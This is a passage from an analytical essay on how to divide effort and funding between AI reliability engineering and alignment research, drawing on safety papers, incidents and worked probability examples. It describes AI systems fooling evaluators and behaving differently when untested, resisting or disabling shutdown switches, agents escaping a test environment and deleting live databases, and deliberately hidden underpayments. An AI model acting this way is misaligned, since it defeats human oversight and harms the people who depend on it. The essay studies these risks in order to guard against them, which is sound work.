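Steinhardt also expected that an AI that learned from experience and ran much faster than a person might change too quickly for trial and error. Most deployed models don't change this way, since their parameters stay fixed between releases, and a company can test each release. The difficulty is the pace of releases. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, agents can handle tasks about ten times as long after a year, so a year-old incident record covers agents that did much shorter work. A company could wait for more evidence before giving a new model longer tasks, but it would lose sales to competitors that didn't wait.

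The third reason is that AI works on open-ended tasks. A safe bridge has to do only a few things, such as stay standing, and engineers can check them through well-understood properties like tensile strength. Nobody has a similarly short list for an assistant that accepts any request. This makes failures harder to see, because software can count only those that somebody has defined. People can still notice others, as ChatGPT's users did when it began to flatter them in 2025, but they are much less likely to notice failures whose effects are slow or that occur in work they can't judge.

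Finally, experience corrects a system's false beliefs more than its bad values. If the airline assistant has the wrong departure time for a flight, events will soon contradict it. But if training has taught it to talk passengers out of refunds they are owed, all its predictions can be right, and nothing will show it that its aim is wrong. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that false beliefs, unlike bad aims, tend to limit the damage a system can do because they make its plans work badly.

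When Steinhardt wrote, engineers hard-coded the goals of almost every system. Developers now train models partly on human ratings, which correct the models' values to some extent. But the ratings can be wrong too, as they were when users gave a thumbs-up to flattery. This reason has probably held up best of the four because it weakens two assumptions. The people who judge a system may not see the failure, and training on their judgments can teach the system to hide it.

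### Systems that adapt to correction

In *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023), Steinhardt applied a similar argument to neural networks. He considers them complex adaptive systems, meaning that their many parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often have unintended results. For example, new highways built to relieve congestion can attract enough drivers to make it worse. He argues that three standard engineering tools (reliability, modularity and redundancy) are either insufficient for such systems or impractical to apply.

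Steinhardt recommends using the best available oversight from the start, which goes against the common engineering habit of starting with simple checks and improving them over time. A model trained under careless evaluators may learn to fool them, then get better at it as the evaluators improve, much as a dose of antibiotics that is too low lets the most resistant bacteria survive and multiply. With strong oversight from the start, a model could succeed at deception only by making a large and unlikely change in its behavior.

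Repeated testing can select for hidden faults even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a test catches 90% of badly behaved models, and a company retrains from scratch until a model passes. If half of its training runs produce a well-behaved model, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If only a tenth do, about 47% will be bad. The company does better if it uses each failed test to find and remove the cause, because that raises the share of training runs that produce good models, which retraining alone does not.

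The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues that people can control a complex system without predicting it perfectly, as long as they know how much it varies. For example, infectious disease has become far less deadly over about 150 years even though bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. A reader of Steinhardt's essay similarly objected that most of his examples involve a single attempt at control, whereas repeated attempts produce feedback that can guide the next one.

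These are good objections to a general claim that complex systems defeat engineering, but they depend on people being able to measure the variability and survive the failed attempts. Recent models often detect when someone is testing them, so test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### A failure that allows no second attempt

Soares compares building smarter-than-human AI to building a space probe. Engineers can send corrected software to a probe only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work, so those parts have to work on the first real attempt.

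Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, develops the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, six years after the lander reached Mars, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA lost contact with the lander and could never send a correction.

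His example of a misleading test is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce 11 months in zero gravity.

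Yudkowsky argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, would combine these problems. Any theory of how to control it has to come from experiments that people survive, which means experiments on systems too weak to kill everyone. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which they may repay only because ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough.

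Trial and error can't prevent an unrecoverable failure, because the first one leaves developers no chance to repair the cause. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing such a failure. The chance of getting through 20 generations without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the failures were survivable, developers would expect to see one in about 100 generations and could then repair the cause. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, since 20 safe generations can't rule out a risk of just under 14% per generation at 95% confidence.

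The argument depends on two further claims. The first is that a serious failure of such a system would be unrecoverable. The space probes show that unrecoverable failures happen, but not how likely AI is to cause one. The second is that the most important faults will stay hidden until it is too late. Developers can study the causes of deception early if weaker models attempt it clumsily for the same reasons that stronger ones would attempt it skillfully, but not if it appears only once it can succeed. Nobody knows how much of what developers learn from weaker models will carry over to stronger ones.

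Yudkowsky concedes that most space probes succeed. He credits this to engineers starting with a design that should work for well-understood reasons, and says that AI developers have nothing comparable. He therefore thinks competent engineers would decline to build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

### Whether an off switch would keep working

Rollback requires that people can always switch the system off. Soares explains why a system that maximizes an expected score might not allow this. Suppose its expected score is 0.9 if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. Preventing the shutdown raises its expected score. Its designers could make the two outcomes equal by adding 0.9 to the score for being switched off. But the system would gain nothing by keeping the switch working, so it might approve a software update that removes the switch as unused code.

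Soares wanted a design that lets people use the shutdown switch, gives the system no incentive to influence whether they do, and gives it a reason to protect the switch from accidental damage. He reported that researchers had found no way to achieve all three.

An ordinary engineer would put the switch outside the system's reach, as Google does by making its repair agents work through a separate control program. This works as long as the barrier holds, but OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026. The calculation also may not describe today's language models, because developers use scores to train them but don't program them to maximize a score in use.

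### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends mainly on the setting in which people use a model. When an attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request can look the same as a marketer's, because the evidence of phishing is in the attacker's other software. They therefore expect email filters and browser protections to stop more phishing than changes to the model would. They also recommend defenses outside the model for cases where a model acts against its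 developer's intentions, since secure infrastructure limits the damage whatever the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to the argument about a single decisive failure is that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite past failures as a reason for this caution. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, the tool had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would be known too late to help. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

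Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system will have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled a factory. This is an argument for assuming that early failures are survivable.

The airline's refunds show how far such a process can be trusted. Suppose the airline raises the assistant's limit from $50 to $500 and then to $5,000, each time after 30,000 refunds without an error. A fault that affects one refund in 1,000, whatever the amount, has almost no chance of getting past the first stage. A fault that affects only refunds of $1,000 or more will get past the first two stages every time. If that fault is an ordinary bug, such as code that misreads the comma in "$1,000", a few simulated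 refunds of that size would expose it. But if the assistant behaves differently only when the money is real, and can tell a simulation from a real request, the simulated refunds will all look fine.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might appear well behaved until it has enough power to do harm, but they call this "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, that AI can help detect deception, and that many defenses lie outside the model. They also say that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluation. This is their weakest point, because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could pass it. Examining the model's internal workings is more promising because it depends less on how the model behaves, though they offer no evidence that the method is reliable enough yet.

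They also name circumstances in which they could be wrong. They say regulators might act too late if people quickly adopted AI for consequential tasks, but they had seen no examples of this. A single agent that controlled almost every consumer device might also cause a catastrophic loss of data. Their analysis excludes military AI.

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS partly contradict this account of adoption. In both cases, an agent could delete a live database before it had proved itself in less important work. But both companies' data turned out to be recoverable, and Replit and Railway changed their systems afterwards. The incidents therefore give more support to the claim that early failures are survivable than to the claim that organizations will be cautious.

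Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on improving resilience, society's ability to cope with surprises. For an engineer, this might mean having backups that the agent can't reach and more than one supplier. Resilience has an advantage over testing because a good backup helps even if nobody predicted the fault. But like trial and error, it works only if enough survives the failure for people to recover.

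### Failures outside the model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may result from poor design. It lists five research problems, including unwanted side effects, rewards that a system can earn in unintended ways, and conditions that differ from those in training.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked whether such lists give people an adequate vocabulary for the difficulties of using AI safely in the real world. They complained that few studies had based their lists on actual deployments and disasters.

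"Unwanted side effects" is a reasonable description of what the agent did in the PocketOS deletion, but it leaves out two faults that were much easier to fix than the model's judgment. The access token had far too much authority, and the hosting company delayed deletions requested by people but not those requested by programs.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies system safety to the International AI Safety Report. System safety looks for the causes of accidents in the whole arrangement of technology, people and organizations. This approach widens the range of failures that ordinary engineering can prevent, because a company can correct a permission or a working practice without understanding the model. It offers less protection against a system that can find and exploit the remaining gaps.

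### Whether AI fails at random or in a consistent direction

Many arguments for extra precautions assume that a dangerous AI would pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors look like that. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the total the error-incoherence. It is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose the airline assistant owes a passenger $230:

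| Refunds it pays | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $200 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| $200 or $230, equally often | 225 | 225 | 0.5 |
| $200 or $260, equally often | 0 | 900 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that compares probabilities. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge and safety topics such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

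The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

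Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that the goals in their tasks were well specified. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and bias could come to dominate. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

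### What critics say about the experiment

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a writer who posts as RobertM, objects that error-incoherence measures what share of the error comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model that almost never fails can have a high error-incoherence, and a broken program that always gives the same answer has a low one. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. The smallest models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path.

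RobertM also thinks the evidence on model size is weak. In one comparison of Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions. In reply, the research team agreed that some of its writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" instead of the broader "incoherence".

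*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result that models are less consistent when they reason for longer. A long argument may justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the pattern could come from the questions and not from the models. That would weaken the hot mess paper's explanation, but an engineer would still have reason to expect less consistent results from longer reasoning.

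Error-incoherence also calls for caution because, on a task that can only succeed or fail, it depends only on how often the model fails, not on why. If the model fails on a share p of attempts, the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The total error is p, so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. If a model deliberately sabotaged one run in 100, it would score 0.99, and 99% of its error would count as variance. This doesn't account for the result for long coding tasks, since models fail more often on harder tasks, which by itself would lower the score.

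### What the results imply for engineers

If errors on long tasks are mostly random, many ordinary methods should work well against them. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. As engineers remove more of the random error, consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of what remains. If variance made up 90% of an assistant's error, for example, averaging 32 answers would remove about 87% of the total error, and bias would make up more than three quarters of the rest.

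Averaging is much less useful for an agent's actions, because it can't undo an action such as deleting a database. Limiting what agents can do and making their actions reversible therefore matter more as their tasks get longer.

If larger models make more consistent errors on easy tasks, targeted tests should find those errors quickly and voting will do little to remove them. Engineers would have to correct the instructions, the training or the reward. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have at least three causes, each needing its own remedy, so a high error-incoherence score doesn't tell an engineer which remedy to use.

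Engineers would have to look at what the failures have in common to distinguish rare accidents from rare deliberate misconduct. If an airline's assistant issues wrong refunds equally often whether or not a clerk is checking, chance or an ordinary bug is a plausible explanation. If it issues them almost entirely when nobody is checking, averaging more answers is the wrong response, and the airline should take away the assistant's authority to pay refunds until engineers know why.

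## Dividing people and money between reliability engineering and alignment research

Rare accidents and rare misconduct need different remedies, and few people have the skills to work on either. Dividing people and money between them depends on where one more researcher or dollar would do the most good, given what others will fund anyway.

How to divide people and money between reliability engineering and alignment research depends on whether the funder is an AI company, a charity or a government. An AI company has to keep its product working, and outsiders usually can't inspect its servers or training code, so it will always employ reliability engineers. It has to decide how much effort to put into faults that don't drive customers away. A charity has to consider whether its grant would change anything. If it pays $1 million for tests that a company would have run anyway, the company saves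 $1 million, which it may spend on releasing products faster. A government can pay for research, and it can also use fines and reporting duties to change how companies spend their own money.

### Whether customers already pay for reliability

The main argument for putting outside money into alignment first is that companies already lose customers when their products are unreliable. If an airline's AI assistant gets refunds wrong, the airline can see the losses in its accounts and switch to another provider. The Claude Code users who canceled their subscriptions in spring 2026 gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve its release process, without any charitable funding. Customers are much less likely to leave because of a flaw in a model's aims that has not yet affected their work.

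This argument is good for crashes, delays and wrong answers that customers can check, but weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of damage, of which the company would have borne only $1 million. Society gains from the safeguard, but the company loses $1 million a year by paying for it.

Companies have too little financial incentive to prevent rare disasters because they can't lose more than they own. If a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Competition can make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed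 346 people. Airlines and passengers care a great deal about crashes, but they reacted too late to prevent these.

Customers also can't punish a fault they don't notice, and they sometimes reward one. In OpenAI's 2025 test, ChatGPT's users preferred the more flattering version. If several providers depend on the same supplier or make the same mistakes, a customer gains little by switching. No provider has much reason to pay for a study of the faults they share, though each has a reason to fix its own.

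Customers also pay for some alignment work. They want an assistant that follows their instructions, so companies train models to do that. Companies have less reason to look for misconduct by models that is rare, hidden or harmful mainly to people other than their customers. Reliability engineering and alignment research therefore both include some work that companies already fund and some that they neglect. A charity that funded "alignment" without checking which kind of work it was supporting could easily pay for product development.

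### Whether liability closes the gap

A company would have to take harm to outsiders into account if everyone it harmed could sue and recover the full cost. California is testing one form of liability. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

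These are unproven allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a large AI company. A penalty of $1 billion would require 200,000 violations by each defendant, which is possible only if the court counts violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The suit also asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take any profits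 from the alleged violations, which could matter much more than the penalty.

Liability based on actual damage understates how serious near misses are. Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets. Compensation for that damage alone might be small even if the same failure could have done far more. California avoids part of this problem by alleging a public nuisance, which concerns risk to the public as well as past losses. But a lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it has, or undo a disaster that nobody can recover from.

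The case also shows how hard it is to assign an incident to one field. OpenAI's spokesperson described the problem as "misaligned model activity", while the complaint emphasizes safeguards and monitoring. Either a properly isolated test environment or models that did not try to escape would have prevented the break-in.

### Where charitable and public money goes

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people. The organization expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research.

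Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and some 2025 figures are missing. The totals also include policy, security and education, so spending on alignment research is lower.

The public programs with available figures are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Canada's contribution is $1 million, which supports four projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). AI developers and charities also set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023, which has more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

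None of these figures include what AI companies spend on their own staff, which probably accounts for most of the money spent on reliability, so the two fields' budgets can't be compared directly. But the growth weakens the claim that alignment lacks money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. If so, another good researcher may now help alignment more than another million dollars would.

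### Whether reliability research also advances capability

Some people hesitate to fund reliability work because it makes AI more capable. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right instead of 99%, its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, and its developer will advertise a more capable agent. A charity that wants to slow the race between AI companies may not want to fund this work.

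In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far progress on safety overlaps with progress on capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. They took this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order.

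| What a high score on the safety test means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long passages (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Gives good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
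| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on the safety tests tied to capability, and present ordinary progress as safety work, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than on those that larger models will solve.

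The result can depend on the measure. *Safetywashing* found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues used as their overall measure of an agent's predictability. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (average squared errors, where lower is better) are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second model's confidence estimates seem much better. Part of the improvement in predictability that Rabanser and colleagues reported may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

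The correlations aren't a reason to favor one field over the other. Scores on tests of human preferences, which many researchers use to measure alignment, correlated strongly with capability, but flattery, which is also an alignment problem, got worse in more capable models. The study concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety, which is a stronger claim than its data support. A test that mostly measures capability is a poor test of alignment, but that doesn't make alignment research useless.

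A problem can also remain serious when the correlation is high. If better models always make fewer refund errors, the correlation is 100%, even if the best model still makes 100 times as many as the airline can accept. And a correlation across models doesn't show that capability alone caused the improvement, because the companies with the largest models may also do the most safety training.

### What later studies found

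More recent work supports the warning about misleading tests but makes the overall pattern look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judge whether records of agents' behavior are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

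On the same test, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with the headline score but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had results for only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18. Correlations from a few dozen models, including the 26 in *Safetywashing*, may therefore change considerably as researchers add more.

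Models with more general knowledge tended to complete more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they also seemed more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such conduct). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve in larger models, some worsen, and many show flat or mixed trends. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

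There is also some evidence that targeted work helps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research on agents and finds that safety training reduced their vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

A funder would do better to decide project by project than field by field, asking whether the next model will probably fix the problem without help. The airline could run the same refund tests on each new model. If the failure rate falls toward the airline's target without special effort, it can stop paying for work on that problem. If the rate stays flat or rises, the problem deserves more attention, whichever field it belongs to.

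### How greater reliability can increase total harm

Companies give more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes, so the total number of mistakes can rise. Suppose an assistant handles 1 million refunds a year. It makes an ordinary mistake in one refund in 1,000, and in one in 100,000 it deliberately underpays a passenger and hides the fact. Engineers then reduce ordinary mistakes to one in 10,000, and airlines respond by giving it 20 million refunds:

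| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a year | 1 million | 20 million |
| Ordinary mistakes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Deliberate underpayments | 10 | 200 |

This is a poor reason to keep systems unreliable, because passengers are better off overall. If clerks make a mistake in one refund in 500, they would have made 38,000 mistakes on the extra 19 million refunds, while the assistant makes 1,900.

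The deliberate underpayments are more worrying, because they rose twentyfold and the engineers did nothing about them. People may also check a system less once it rarely makes visible mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who can't tell when to trust a model may defer to it too much and give up too much control. Andrew Critch and David Krueger similarly warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that safety methods could create a false sense of security if they work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones. The need for alignment research therefore grows as reliability improves, at least if companies keep extending what their systems are allowed to do.

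### Proposals for combining the two kinds of work

Several researchers reject putting one field first. Hendrycks and colleagues list four areas of safety research: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering the system (alignment), and improving the surroundings in which people use AI (systemic safety). The last area includes computer security and the quality of official decisions.

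Hendrycks and colleagues compare the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. A system with good aims may still fail in conditions it has never met, or an attacker may take over the software that runs it. Robustness doesn't make a system safe if its aims are bad. They conclude that safety requires research in all four areas, but they don't say how much each should get, and they call the cheese model highly simplified. One problem with the model is that a capable system with bad aims might look for the holes, which would then line up more often than chance would predict.

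They also argue for starting early, citing a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that found about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. That finding supports early spending on both fields, since permissions and logging are as hard to add later as good aims.

Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* explains the dispute as a difference in method. He describes an engineering approach that starts from problems in existing systems, including minor ones that will probably get worse, and a philosophy approach that starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible today. He says that strong supporters of engineering tend to consider the other side confused and ungrounded, while strong supporters of philosophy think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.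 Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side, but with more sympathy for philosophy than most machine learning researchers had.

Each method can find problems that the other misses. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system trained to win human approval might learn to deceive the people who judge it. OpenAI's 2025 update that made its model flatter users was a mild example of winning approval in the wrong way. But nobody could have deduced from first principles that an access token in an unrelated file would let an agent delete PocketOS's database. One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that the researchers most worried about catastrophe treat every safety problem as a possible machine learning research problem, instead of taking a broad engineering approach that draws on many disciplines.

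The two fields also depend on each other because an alignment method does no good if engineers implement it wrongly. OpenAI's researchers had a workable method for learning from human ratings in 2019, but a coding error reversed the reward. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning taught it to conceal shortcuts. As a rough model,

chance of success = chance that the method is sound × chance that the company implements it correctly

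Suppose an alignment method has a 60% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of being implemented correctly. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of success. Raising the chance of correct implementation to 90% raises the chance of success to 54%. But if the method has only a 10% chance of being sound, even perfect implementation leaves the chance of success at 10%. Reliability engineering is therefore most valuable to alignment once researchers have a method that probably works. This calculation is too strict in one respect, since many implementation errors do little damage.

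In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want AI safety research to reconnect with ordinary safety engineering. They worry that a focus on human extinction drives away people who care about safety but doubt such predictions. The largest group of the 383 papers they reviewed dealt with noise and unusual data, a standard reliability problem. Undesirable behavior was the least common of their eight categories.

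The review is good evidence that much safety research resembles traditional engineering, but not that alignment gets too much or too little attention. The database search covered mainly peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, so it missed many of the preprints and online discussions where alignment researchers publish. The search terms also included words beginning with "robust", which would bring in many papers on noisy data.

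A broad definition of safety has to include work that isn't engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many projects aim to prevent harm from AI without using recognizable engineering methods. A funder that treated the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude these projects, even if some turned out to be the most useful.

### A worked comparison

A funder can make its assumptions explicit with a simple formula:

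value of a project = chance that the problem matters × harm if it does × share of the harm that the project removes × chance that nobody else would fund the work

Suppose a charity can pay for one of two projects, each costing $1 million. The reliability project would reduce failures that do $50 billion of damage, and it would remove one part in 10,000 of that. The alignment project addresses misconduct that may never occur but would do $10 trillion of damage if it did, and it would remove one part in 100,000. Two funders might reasonably fill in the other numbers differently:

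| | Reliability, first funder | Alignment, first funder | Reliability, second funder | Alignment, second funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the problem matters | 100% | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| Harm if it does | $50 billion | $10 trillion | $50 billion | $10 trillion |
| Share removed | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Chance nobody else would pay | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Value | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |

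A funder who thinks companies will nearly always pay for reliability themselves should choose alignment research. Suppose a second funder has found a reliability project that companies neglect, perhaps a study of failures that several providers share, and thinks severe misconduct is less likely than the first funder does. The second funder should choose reliability engineering.

Neither set of numbers is unreasonable, and they differ in only two probabilities. If the first funder lowered only the chance of misconduct, to 1%, the projects would be equally valuable. If it raised only the chance that nobody else would pay for reliability, from 10% to 60%, the reliability project would be slightly more valuable.

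The share of harm that a project removes is probably the hardest number to estimate. If the alignment project removed one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, its value would rise tenfold and even the second funder should prefer it. A funder who counts human extinction as a far greater loss than $10 trillion would also prefer it under nearly any of these assumptions, unless the project has almost no chance of helping. The formula leaves out how each project affects the other problem. For example, people delegate more to AI systems when the systems are more reliable.

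When a person chooses a career, the share removed depends on their skill as well as the project. An experienced site reliability engineer who would accomplish ten times as much by testing backups as by studying models' aims should probably test backups, even if an average researcher would do more good in alignment. Under the first funder's numbers, that engineer's reliability work would be worth $5 million, twice as much as the alignment project.
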